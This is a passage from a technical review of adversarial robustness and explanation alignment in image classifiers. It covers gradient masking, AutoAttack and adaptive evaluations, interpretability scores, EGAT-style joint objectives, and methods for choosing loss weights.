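If only size matters, all five networks should be about equally robust. If location matters, the location network should be more robust than the shuffled one. If direction matters, the network with the intact difference should also be more robust than the one with wrong signs. Reversing a quarter of the signs lowers the cosine with the original difference to about one half, so in a linear classifier it would roughly halve the L2 distance to the boundary.

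The researcher should then repeat the experiment, holding constant the gradient's size divided by the margin. To a first approximation, this puts the boundary equally far from the image in every network. If an advantage for direction disappears in the repeat, it came from a larger margin for the same gradient size. Otherwise, it must come from how the network's output curves as the input moves away from the image.

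Both versions need several values of ε, including very small ones, where the first-order bound is most accurate. The researcher should also measure the cosine and the gradient's size on test images, because a network can match its targets in training but lose much of that alignment on new images, as the networks of Lin and colleagues did.

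## How attacks and interpretability scores affect the answer

Every test of the four views depends on a robust accuracy and an interpretability score. A weak attack overstates robust accuracy, so an alignment loss can seem to protect a network when it doesn't. The interpretability score can also mislead, because a badly chosen one can rise even when the explanations are no better.

### Gradient masking

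An attack can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the network's true robustness. It can be far too high if the attack follows the input gradient and training has reshaped that gradient, as many alignment losses are designed to do.

This failure is called gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a local gradient that does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. Suppose a network has one input, x, and outputs "dog" while its score is positive. The clean image is at x = 0, and the attacker may change x by up to 0.03.

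| Score | Gradient at x = 0 | Where a one-step attack goes | Score there | Score at x = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 40x | −40 | 0.03 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 − 40x + 0.5 sin(100x) | +10 | −0.03 | 2.13 | −0.13 |

The ripple in the second score reverses the gradient but leaves the adversarial example at 0.03 in place. A one-step attack therefore moves the wrong way, and PGD with small steps from the clean image gets stuck near x = −0.006, where the score is still 0.96. A random start would often let the attack succeed here, but if thousands of inputs each had such a ripple, every random start would put many of them on the wrong side. An alignment loss with a positive reference gradient would be lower for the second score, although that score is almost as easy to attack as the first.

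Masking has been common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the nine defences it examined from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on it. Researchers later began to treat five typical signs of masking as a complete test for it. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that these signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the test and still appear robust because of masking.

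### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack partly to correct weaknesses of PGD such as its fixed step size. AutoAttack shrinks the step when progress stalls.

The usual classification loss can also make PGD fail, because its gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With two classes and a score gap of 5, the loss gradient is only 0.7% as long as the gradient of the gap itself. If a developer multiplies every score by 100, that factor becomes about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. PGD then stays where it started, even though the network's answers and adversarial examples are unchanged. AutoAttack therefore also uses a loss that divides the gap between the top two scores by the gap between the first and third, so rescaling cancels out.

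The full collection includes PGD with each of these losses, along with FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and Square Attack, which searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein retested 49 networks from published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 networks, it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

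One of those 13 had been trained to have readable gradients. In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) used a method they called JARN to train a classifier so that a second network would classify its loss gradients as real images. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8/255, the classifier's accuracy was 50.0% after five steps of PGD, 27.6% after ten and 15.5% after 20. AutoAttack reduced it to 0.26%.

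The table compares JARN with an adversarially trained network and two other defences that Croce and Hein retested on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentage accuracies under perturbation limits of about 8/255.

| Network | Published | PGD, usual loss | PGD, rescaled loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARN | 15.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
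| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |

No single attack was reliable. Attacks using the usual loss failed badly on the second network, and the gradient-free attack failed on JARN. The adversarially trained network, however, gave similar results under all the gradient-based attacks.

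JARN's developers tested for masking by attacking it with adversarial examples made for another network, which should work better than a direct attack if the gradients are masked. These examples worked much worse, leaving 76.7% accuracy. The gradients were probably not masked, since a longer gradient attack later defeated JARN almost completely. The original attack's twenty steps were too few, and the steady fall in accuracy from 50.0% to 15.5% had already suggested that more steps would lower it further. One of the students that copied a robust teacher's gradients showed a similar decline, so its final figure may also be too high.

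### Attacks adapted to the defence

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network, so a defence with an unusual component can defeat all of them. In an adaptive evaluation, the researcher studies how the defence works and designs an attack to get around it.

Zhang and colleagues did this for a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. Its gradients are perceptually aligned, meaning that an unlimited attack that starts from a blank image and raises the "cat" score produces cat-like features. The defence's developers cited this as evidence of its robustness.

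The next table shows how accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the attack improved, with the L∞ limit always at 8/255. Each of the last three rows adds to the one above it.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Attack a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then reuse the images | 32.6% |
| Average the gradient over the defence's random noise | 27.5% |
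| Use more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The tests used only 100 images, but a 50-point fall is far too large to be chance. A network can therefore have gradients that look right to people and still lose most of its accuracy under attack, so aligned gradients do not guarantee robustness. The result is weaker evidence about alignment losses, because the defence's gradients come from its architecture, not from such a loss.

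Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found only 60% of these examples.

Attacks can also be too strong by mistake. In the first version of the evaluation, a bug let the perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size, which made the defence look worse than it was. One of the defence's developers found the error. The corrected version saves the attacked images and uses a separate program to test them against the defence.

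### Robust accuracy and average perturbation size

Average perturbation size, the measure used for the harmonized networks, can rank networks differently from robust accuracy, and robust accuracies at different limits can also disagree. Suppose the smallest successful changes to four images have lengths of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.4 for network A, and 0.8 each for network B. Network A has the larger average, 1.0 against 0.8. Network B has the higher robust accuracy at a limit of 0.5, 100% against 25%, but network A has the higher robust accuracy at a limit of 1, 25% against 0%.

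| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average smallest change | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 25% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 1 | 25% | 0% |

Average robust accuracy equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation limit ε, so it gives weight to limits that may not matter to the developer. Publishing the whole curve avoids this problem because readers can look up the accuracy at the relevant limit.

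### The evaluations behind the main claims

The table compares how four of the main studies measured robustness. None of them used an attack designed for the particular network under test.

| Study | Attack | Steps | Limit ε | Dataset | Adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganz and colleagues | AutoAttack | Preset | 0.5 in L2, 8/255 in L∞ | CIFAR-10 and others | No |
| Linsley and colleagues | L2 PGD, with a binary search for the smallest limit that works | 3 | Not fixed | 1,000 ImageNet images | No |
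| *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* | PGD | 10 | 0.02 | VLCS and Terra Incognita | No |
| Hoak and colleagues | AutoAttack | Preset | 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 in L∞ | ImageNet | No |

A stronger attack can only lower robust accuracy, so it can erase a reported gain but cannot create one between two networks that already score close to zero. At the ε reported at Location 46 in the explanation-guided study, the ordinary and aligned networks both kept less than 5% accuracy, so there would still be almost no difference between them under any stronger attack.

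The 26-point gain at Location 38 is much less certain. On Caltech101, an undefended network kept 38.51% accuracy under the same ten-step attack, which suggests either that the attack missed many adversarial examples or that the classes in Caltech101 are unusually easy to tell apart. If a stronger attack removed the gain, that would strengthen the case for independence.

The main result of Ganz and colleagues has better support. All four of their target types gave substantial L2 robustness under AutoAttack. Their classifiers are also ordinary networks, without random noise or an unusual voting rule that an adaptive attack could remove. The gain would probably remain under an adaptive attack, though it might be smaller.

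Some doubt remains because JARN also trained gradients to look like images and ended with almost no robustness. However, JARN passes the gradient through a small extra network before comparing it with real images, so its loss constrains the raw gradient less than that of Ganz and colleagues, which fixes a direction for every class. One of the attacks on Ensemble Everything Everywhere would be a useful further test. It starts with three times the permitted limit and gradually shrinks it, which could help an attacker escape a region near the image where training has distorted the gradient.

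The tolerance figures for harmonized networks are the least reliable, because a three-step attack can miss smaller changes that would fool the network. The units are also unclear, because the stated search range ends at 10 but the reported averages are 14.69 and 23.95.

Hoak and colleagues chose small perturbation limits so that the models' scores would vary instead of all being zero. Because they used AutoAttack and excluded the masked models, a weak attack is unlikely to explain the weak correlations they found.

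### Four interpretability scores

The choice of interpretability score matters as much as the choice of attack. Two scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, test a saliency map by altering the image. Comprehensiveness is how much the network's confidence falls when the highlighted region is removed, so a good map scores high. Sufficiency is how much confidence falls when only that region is kept, so a good map scores low. Two other scores compare the map with human judgement. Intersection over union measures overlap with an object mask, dividing the area shared by the highlighted region and the object by the total area they cover. Correlation with a human importance map measures how similarly the network's map and people rank the parts of the image.

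For example, a photograph of a dog might be divided into six patches. The network's map ranks them face, grass, body, fence, legs, sky, while people rank them face, body, legs, grass, fence, sky. The top three patches in each ranking form the highlighted region. The dog covers the face, body and legs. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the whole image. The table compares the network's map with a copy of the human map, using invented probabilities for the altered images.

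| Score | Network's map | Copy of the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Sufficiency | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Overlap with the dog | 2/4 = 0.5 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Rank correlation with people | 0.71 | 1 |

This network relies partly on the grass. The human map leaves the grass out, so it gets perfect results on the last two scores but does worse on the first two. In a study that measures only overlap, a map that hides a fault in the model could therefore score higher than one that shows it.

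Overlap is still useful for finding such faults when the map is reliable. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan added a coloured square to the corner of MNIST images and trained two networks, one with colours that matched the digit and one with random colours. Both networks were at least 98% accurate on images with matching colours. But the strongest gradient fell on the digit in 69.9% of images for the network trained with random colours and in 4.8% for the network trained with matching colours. Randomising the colours cut the latter network's accuracy to 46.1%.

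Even the sound network had an average overlap of only 0.294 with the digit. A sound network can score low if its map highlights only part of the digit, even though that part may be enough to recognise it. The score is more useful for comparing networks than for judging one alone.

### Scoring a network on its training target

Harmonized networks learn to match the human importance maps in ClickMe. Linsley and colleagues then scored the networks by the correlation between successful attacks and ClickMe maps for other images. An L2 attack mostly follows the gradient, so this score is close to the training target. The high scores show that the training worked on new images, but a network could score high without basing its answers on the features that people marked.

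In the ripple example, the gradient at the clean image is +10, so a map that keeps the signs would show that raising x makes "dog" more likely. But raising x by 0.03 changes the answer from "dog" to something else. That gradient would still improve an interpretability score based on the same reference as the alignment loss.

The explanation-guided study avoids this problem. It trains Grad-CAM maps to match a greyscale copy of the image but scores them by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, neither of which uses that copy.

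### Readable maps and faithful maps

A map is readable if a person can make sense of it, and faithful if it shows what determined the network's answer. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) note in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that several methods produce better-looking maps than the plain gradient but fail a basic test of faithfulness that the plain gradient passes. The maps from these methods hardly change when researchers randomise the network or its training labels.

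Shah and colleagues devised a stricter test for the gradient, called DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top-ranked pixels, and another that keeps only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels.
3. Train a new network on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

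If the new networks are 80% and 65% accurate, the score is +15 points. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative. Across four image datasets, adversarially trained networks passed consistently. Ordinary networks sometimes failed badly, though a small one passed on SVHN.

A weakness of retraining is that the new network may use information the original ignored. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset where they knew which information was useful. Each image had an MNIST digit in one half and a fixed pattern in the other, with the halves in random order. Ordinary networks had large gradients in both halves, while adversarially trained networks had them only on the digit.

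An ordinary network stays sensitive to both halves because a digit could have appeared in either. Shah and colleagues prove this for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer. The gradient on the fixed pattern is misleading about what determined the answer, but it correctly shows that a small change there would affect the score, which an attacker could exploit. Adversarial training seems to remove this sensitivity, which would make the network harder to attack and its map more faithful.

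This strengthens the view that robust training improves interpretability, because the improvement goes beyond appearance. It does not show that training a map to look right would have the same effect.

The 2026 explanation-guided study measured faithfulness without retraining, but its scores are harder to interpret. At Location 100, adding alignment to adversarial training raised comprehensiveness from 59.66 to 86.47 but worsened sufficiency from 43.17 to 51.28. Both scores would rise if the network had become less confident whenever part of an image was missing, regardless of what its map highlighted. Removing a random region of the same size would test this.

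The opposite problem appeared on Caltech101, where removing the highlighted region lowered an ordinary network's confidence by only 0.48 points. The map may have highlighted the wrong region, or the rest of the image may have been enough to identify the object.

Confidence also affects comparisons between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed the network's confidence in its prediction for the whole image, and adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident. If such a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, it can score at most 0.6, even if its map is perfectly faithful.

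## How to combine alignment and adversarial training

A developer who wants a classifier to be both robust and interpretable can combine adversarial training and an alignment loss in one objective. The weights are hard to choose because a setting that improves the attribution maps may reduce clean or robust accuracy.

### The joint objective, term by term

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* sets out the fullest objective of this kind, called EGAT:

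L_total = L_class + 0.5 · L_adv + 1 · L_guide + 1 · L_mix

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on clean images. The second compares each clean image x with an adversarial version x′, which PGD finds by raising the classification loss:

L_adv = KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) + 0.2 · ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖₂

The KL part penalises a change in the class probabilities, and the other part penalises a change in the Grad-CAM map A. Map stability has a weight of 0.2 inside a term weighted by 0.5, so its overall weight is only 0.1. L_adv doesn't use the correct label, so it wouldn't penalise a network that gave the same wrong answer to both images. Only the other terms would correct that error.

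The third term is the alignment loss. It is the binary cross-entropy between the map and a guide map M, which by default is a greyscale copy of the image:

L_guide = −[M · log A + (1 − M) · log(1 − A)]

If the guide value at a pixel is 0.8, the loss is 0.50 when the map value is also 0.8 and 1.33 when it is 0.2.

The last term is the mixup regulariser. For an image that blends 70% of one dog photograph with 30% of another, it penalises any prediction other than "dog" and any attribution map other than the same 70:30 blend of the two photographs' maps. It also penalises the total attribution, ‖A(x)‖₁, to keep maps concise.

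That last part works against the guide map. At a pixel with a guide value of 0.5, L_guide alone is lowest when the map value is 0.5. Adding the map value with equal weight moves the minimum to 0.29, so even perfect optimisation would not reproduce the guide.

EGAT's weight on the KL term looks low compared with common practice. TRADES, a 2019 form of adversarial training, adds a similar KL term to the clean loss, and its developers recommend a weight of 6 on CIFAR-10, according to *SORA* (2026). EGAT's weight is a twelfth of that. The two weights are not fully comparable, because TRADES runs its attack on the KL term and the datasets differ, but a developer who needs more robustness than EGAT provides could reasonably raise EGAT's KL weight first.

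### Training cost and the choice of maps

EGAT reportedly achieves 37% higher robust accuracy for 16% more training time per epoch. The 16% can hardly be relative to ordinary training, because a ten-step attack needs ten extra forward and backward passes for every batch. It is more plausibly relative to another compute-intensive method. Grad-CAM itself adds little computation, because its gradient only goes back to the last convolutional layer, which in a ResNet-50 is followed by just a pooling step and one linear layer. A loss on the input gradient requires differentiating through the whole network twice.

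The researchers also varied the attribution method and the guide map. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent on three VLCS datasets not used in training. The paper's caption lists VOC2007 as the training set, but the numbers match the paper's results for training on Caltech101.

| Training | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.11 | 34.66 | 48.01 | 36.9 |
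| EGAT with Grad-CAM | 38.15 | 39.04 | 46.59 | 41.3 |
| EGAT with SmoothGrad | 40.51 | 44.50 | 50.20 | 45.1 |
| EGAT with integrated gradients | 35.79 | 42.44 | 50.94 | 43.1 |
| EGAT with Finer-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 38.49 | 44.44 | 45.16 | 42.7 |
| Grad-CAM, guide with slight noise | 38.02 | 38.58 | 46.55 | 41.1 |
| Grad-CAM, guide with heavy noise | 36.86 | 37.42 | 40.96 | 38.4 |
| Grad-CAM, human-made guide | 40.19 | 45.44 | 56.80 | 47.5 |

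SmoothGrad beat Grad-CAM on all three datasets, while integrated gradients and Finer-CAM each did worse on one. Human-made guides had the largest effect, an average gain of about six points over greyscale ones.

The heavy noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the guide's values run from 0 to 1, so the noise must have hidden most of the image. The network still did better on average than one with ordinary training, so some of EGAT's benefit on unfamiliar datasets probably comes from its other terms.

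### What the theoretical bound assumes

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* also offers a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network can do on new data than on its n training images. With d input values and probability at least 1 − p, the adversarial risk on new data exceeds the risk on training data by at most a constant times

[(κ_f + κ_A) · √d + log(1/p)] / √n

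Here κ_f and κ_A are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the class probabilities and the attribution map can change with the input. The risk is the error rate under attack plus a penalty for changes in the map.

The argument treats the map as the input gradient, whereas the method trains Grad-CAM maps. It also requires the loss to change gradually with the input, but the loss counts errors, so it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. A loss that rises gradually as the margin shrinks would fix this second problem, though the bound would then depend on the margin.

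Requiring the network's output to change gradually with its input isn't enough to produce the 1/√n rate either. For the set of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the gap shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of input values. A standard ImageNet-sized photograph has 150,528 values, so the gap hardly shrinks at all. A sound proof would have to use some further property of the network, such as the size of its weights.

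Even if the bound held, it would not favour EGAT over ordinary adversarial training. Removing the map penalty removes κ_A, so ordinary adversarial training has the tighter bound when κ_f is equal. EGAT could have the tighter bound only if its training made κ_f much smaller. The theorem does not establish this, so the case for EGAT rests on its experiments.

### Gradient alignment on top of adversarial training

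Ganz and colleagues tested a direction loss in the same role. They added their cosine loss to L2 adversarial training of a ResNet-18, with a weight of 0.2, and to TRADES training of a larger network, WRN-34-10, against L∞ attacks, with a weight of 0.5. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at the same limits as in their main experiment.

| Training | Clean | Robust, L2 | Robust, L∞ |
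|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, L2, with alignment | 85.54% | 61.73% | 23.52% |
| Change | −1.25 | +0.91 | +3.89 |
| TRADES, L∞ | 83.04% | 57.41% | 43.54% |
| TRADES, L∞, with alignment | 84.59% | 62.66% | 45.78% |
| Change | +1.55 | +5.25 | +2.24 |

In both cases, alignment helped more against the kind of attack the network had not trained on. It may therefore be most useful to a developer who cannot predict which norm an attacker will use.

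Together with the earlier results for diffusion targets, the ResNet-18 figures allow a rough comparison of alignment with and without adversarial training. Under L2 attacks, alignment raised robust accuracy by 55.4 points in an ordinary network but by only 0.9 points in an adversarially trained one. Under L∞ attacks, the gains were 24.0 and 3.9 points. The two kinds of training were partial substitutes in this network, although the alignment weight was 1.5 in one comparison and 0.2 in the other. Against L∞ attacks, the network trained with both methods was no more robust than the one trained with alignment alone (23.52% against 23.97%), but its clean accuracy was seven points higher.

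Each figure comes from a single training run. Variation between runs could account for the 0.91-point gain, though probably not for the larger ones.

A more serious concern is that the TRADES baseline is weak by current standards. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) report recent averages over three runs. Their networks have the same basic design, and the numbers in each network's name give its depth and width. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also perturbs the network's weights in the worst direction during training. All figures are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

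| Training | Network | Clean | Robust | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 83.04% | 43.54% | Ganz and colleagues |
| TRADES with alignment | WRN-34-10 | 84.59% | 45.78% | Ganz and colleagues |
| TRADES | WRN-28-4 | 84.21% | 49.53% | Ye and colleagues |
| TRADES | WRN-28-10 | 85.35% | 51.88% | Wang, Ye and colleagues |
| Adversarial | WRN-34-10 | 85.74% | 51.84% | Ye and colleagues |
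| AWP | WRN-34-10 | 86.13% | 53.51% | Ye and colleagues |
| ExGrad | WRN-34-10 | 85.30% | 53.98% | Ye and colleagues |

Plain TRADES on the much smaller WRN-28-4 was almost four points more robust than the large network with alignment. The alignment loss may have compensated for a fault in the baseline's training that a better recipe would have avoided. That fault may be robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training. Ye and colleagues saw this in ordinary adversarial training after epoch 100, and both 2026 groups kept the best checkpoint rather than the last. Adding the cosine loss to AWP or to a current version of TRADES would show whether it still helps.

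### Refinement guided by LIME

A third way to combine the two goals alternates between explaining the network and retraining it. The loop in *Explainability-Guided Defense* starts from an ordinary network and runs like this:

1. Compute LIME attributions for the training images.
2. Flag a pixel if its attribution is high although a reference network finds it unimportant, if its input gradient is large, or if its attribution varies a lot under small perturbations.
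3. Set the flagged pixels to zero.
4. Retrain on a sum of the classification loss, the same loss on one-step adversarial examples, and the average squared gradient at the flagged pixels.
5. Return to the first step until robustness or the attribution maps stop changing.

The method resembles the one Guesmi and colleagues built from saliency-guided training, but it flags pixels by three criteria instead of masking those with the smallest gradients. The next table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack before and after refinement.

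| Dataset | Attack | ε | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-step | 0.01 | 54.29% | 72.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | One-step | 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-step | 0.01 | 30.41% | 43.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-step | 0.03 | 11.38% | 24.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.01 | 23.06% | 41.96% |

These gains are large, but one-step adversarial training alone might have produced most of them. The perturbation limits are also small. An ε of 0.01 is about a third of the usual 8/255.

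Results on CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects to the CIFAR-10 test images, give a further reason for caution. On foggy images at ε = 0.03, the refined network kept 57.48% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 2.01% under PGD. This gap suggests that, at least on those images, the network learned to resist the attack it trained on without becoming robust. Average accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 was also higher on the corrupted images (84.81%) than on the clean ones (71.41%). Corruption normally makes images harder to classify, so the two sets of results may come from networks trained differently.

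The paper's theoretical argument sets the gradient at the flagged pixels to zero, then divides the margin by the gradient's norm to get a minimum distance to the decision boundary. This can overstate the distance. For a linear score with a margin of 1 and a gradient of (0.3, 0.4), the L2 distance to the boundary is 1/0.5 = 2, but if the second pixel is flagged, the formula gives 1/0.3 = 3.3. The researchers assume that refinement has made the flagged gradients small, but an L∞ attacker can change all the pixels at once, so a thousand gradients of 0.01 have the same effect as a single gradient of 10.

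### Choosing the weights

None of these methods comes with weights that would suit every dataset. A developer can find suitable ones as follows, with λ_adv for the weight on the adversarial term and λ_align for the weight on the alignment loss:

1. Fix the threat model, the attack for the final evaluation and the explanation scores before training anything.
2. Train the four networks of the two-by-two test, with several random starts each.
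3. Sweep both weights over a logarithmic grid, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10.
4. Discard every dominated model, meaning one that another model equals or beats on all measures and beats on at least one. The models that remain form the Pareto front.
5. Set a minimum for clean accuracy and one for robust accuracy, and choose the model with the best explanations among those that meet both.

If the second step shows that adding alignment to adversarial training does not improve the explanations at any reasonable weight, the developer can leave alignment out and skip the remaining steps.

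A logarithmic grid makes sense because doubling a weight matters about equally at any scale, and because the right order of magnitude is rarely known in advance. The search is manageable for small images. Ye and colleagues needed 44 seconds per epoch to train WRN-28-4 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with one H100, a current data-centre processor. At 200 epochs, a run takes about two and a half hours, so the 25 runs of the grid would take about 61 hours, not counting the extra time for the alignment loss. Repeating only the best few settings from new random starts limits the total time.

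Sweeping a single weight can show where to set it. In TRADES results on WRN-28-4, raising the weight from 3 to 6 increased robust accuracy by 2.0 points and reduced clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Raising it from 6 to 9 increased robust accuracy by only 0.4 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 points, so most developers would stop near 6.

The setting that scores best in the sweep can depend on the attack used. ExGrad's setting R limits how far it can depart from an equal mix of its training signals. On WRN-34-10, raising R from 0.8 to 1.0 increased accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 58.97% to 61.77%, but reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.98% to 52.65%. PGD takes less compute, so a developer can use it to eliminate poor settings, but should rank the remaining ones with AutoAttack.

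The choice also needs its own validation images. Both 2026 studies kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD, and Ye and colleagues measured that accuracy on the test set. Selecting on the test set makes all the figures slightly optimistic, though the comparison stays fair because the same rule was applied to every method. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) notes that a model on the Pareto front for the training data may not be on it for new data.

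Some researchers replace the last two steps with a single score. Wang, Ye and colleagues use both the mean and the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy. The harmonic mean penalises imbalance, so a network with 95% clean and 0% robust accuracy has a mean of 47.5% but a harmonic mean of 0%. Both scores are convenient for ranking models, but neither includes interpretability, and both can favour a model that fails a fixed requirement. Two minimums express a developer's needs more directly.

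### Why a weighted sum can miss a good model

A sweep over λ_adv and λ_align minimises a weighted sum of losses each time, and some models on the Pareto front are not the minimum of any weighted sum. Suppose three networks have these losses:

| Network | Robustness loss | Alignment loss | Equal-weight average | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| R | 9 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

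No network dominates another. With a weight of w on the first loss and 1 − w on the second, P scores 9 − 8w, R scores 1 + 8w and Q always scores 6. For any w, P or R scores 5 or less, so Q never has the lowest score.

The reason can be seen on a graph with the two losses as axes, where all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a statistics paper, explains that such a line cannot touch a part of the front that bends away from it. Chebyshev scalarisation minimises the largest weighted loss instead of the sum, and *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) notes that this method does not have the same limitation. With equal weights, Chebyshev scalarisation selects Q.

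Choosing between P and R at random for each image would give an average of 5 on each loss, better than Q on both. But that average doesn't help a user who needs a robust answer and a readable map for the same image.

The problem may be less common in practice than in theory. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments in which weighted sums did at least as well as more complex optimisers. In an experiment on reducing bias, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* compared weighted sums with a method that can reach every part of the front. The two fronts looked similar, though the weighted sums needed more settings to cover the front. It is sensible to start with the weighted sum and look for jumps. If a small change in a weight moves the results from P to R with nothing in between, the developer can try the Chebyshev version, or minimise the alignment loss while holding the robustness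 loss below a fixed limit.

### When the two losses conflict

During training, the developer can check whether the two losses are pushing the weights in different directions by comparing the gradient of each loss with respect to the weights, not the input. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) calls two such gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative.

Suppose the gradient with respect to the weights is (2, 0) for the adversarial loss and (−1, 1) for the alignment loss. The cosine between these gradients is −0.71, so they partly conflict. Training on the sum of the losses moves the weights in the direction (−1, −1), which lowers the adversarial loss but, to a first approximation, does not change the alignment loss. Gradient surgery removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, which leaves (1, 1) and (0, 1). These add up to (1, 2),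 and a step in the opposite direction, (−1, −2), lowers both losses.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, applied the idea to the clean and adversarial losses. They measured conflict by

μ = ‖g_c‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − cos(g_c, g_a))

where g_c and g_a are the weight gradients of the two losses. They proved that an upper limit on μ grows with the square of the attack limit. In a linear classifier that separated handwritten ones from twos, where they could compute the worst-case attack exactly, μ itself grew almost quadratically. A larger ε therefore makes the balance between clean and robust accuracy harder to strike, which is another reason to fix the threat model first.

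Their method replaces the fixed weight with a target cosine between the adversarial and clean gradients. When the cosine is below the target, the method adds just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to reach it. For perpendicular gradients of equal length and a target of 0.8, it adds 1.33 times the clean gradient. If the cosine exceeds the target, the method uses the clean gradient alone. The update therefore switches abruptly from almost purely adversarial just below the target to purely clean just above it.

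Gradient conflict is a useful warning, but *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the share of conflicting gradients correlated poorly with final performance in experiments with many tasks and image domains. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) showed in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that a plain sum of losses with ordinary regularisation matched or beat specialised methods. They suggest that those methods work partly as regularisers.

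These studies compared separate tasks, or clean and adversarial losses, so the cosine between the gradients of an adversarial loss and an alignment loss could behave differently. A developer who measures it should also compute the cosine between gradients of the same loss on two different batches. If both cosines are near zero, the first may only reflect noise.

### Schedules and adaptive weights

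The best weights may also change during training. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) keeps the TRADES weight small at first so that the network learns to classify, then raises it. A similar schedule would suit an alignment loss, since the map of a network that cannot yet classify contains little information about the object. EGAT's developers suggest lowering the alignment weight whenever the network is very uncertain about perturbed images, to avoid enforcing an unreliable map.

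ExGrad adjusts how it combines three gradients for every batch. The gradients come from clean images, adversarial images, and adversarial images with the network's weights perturbed. Ye and colleagues argue that the angle between two gradients does not show how an update will affect the margin on adversarial examples, so they measure the effect. ExGrad takes a tiny trial step along each gradient, records how the margins change, undoes the step, and then solves for the best combination.

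The solution usually gave the clean gradient a negative coefficient, which no sweep over positive weights could find. With that coefficient fixed by hand, lowering it from 0.1 to −0.2 raised accuracy under PGD from 55.53% to 57.40% but reduced clean accuracy from 84.91% to 81.17%. Most of the benefit did not require constant adaptation, since a fixed mix taken from the averages of earlier runs reached 58.35% under PGD, compared with 58.95% for the adaptive version.

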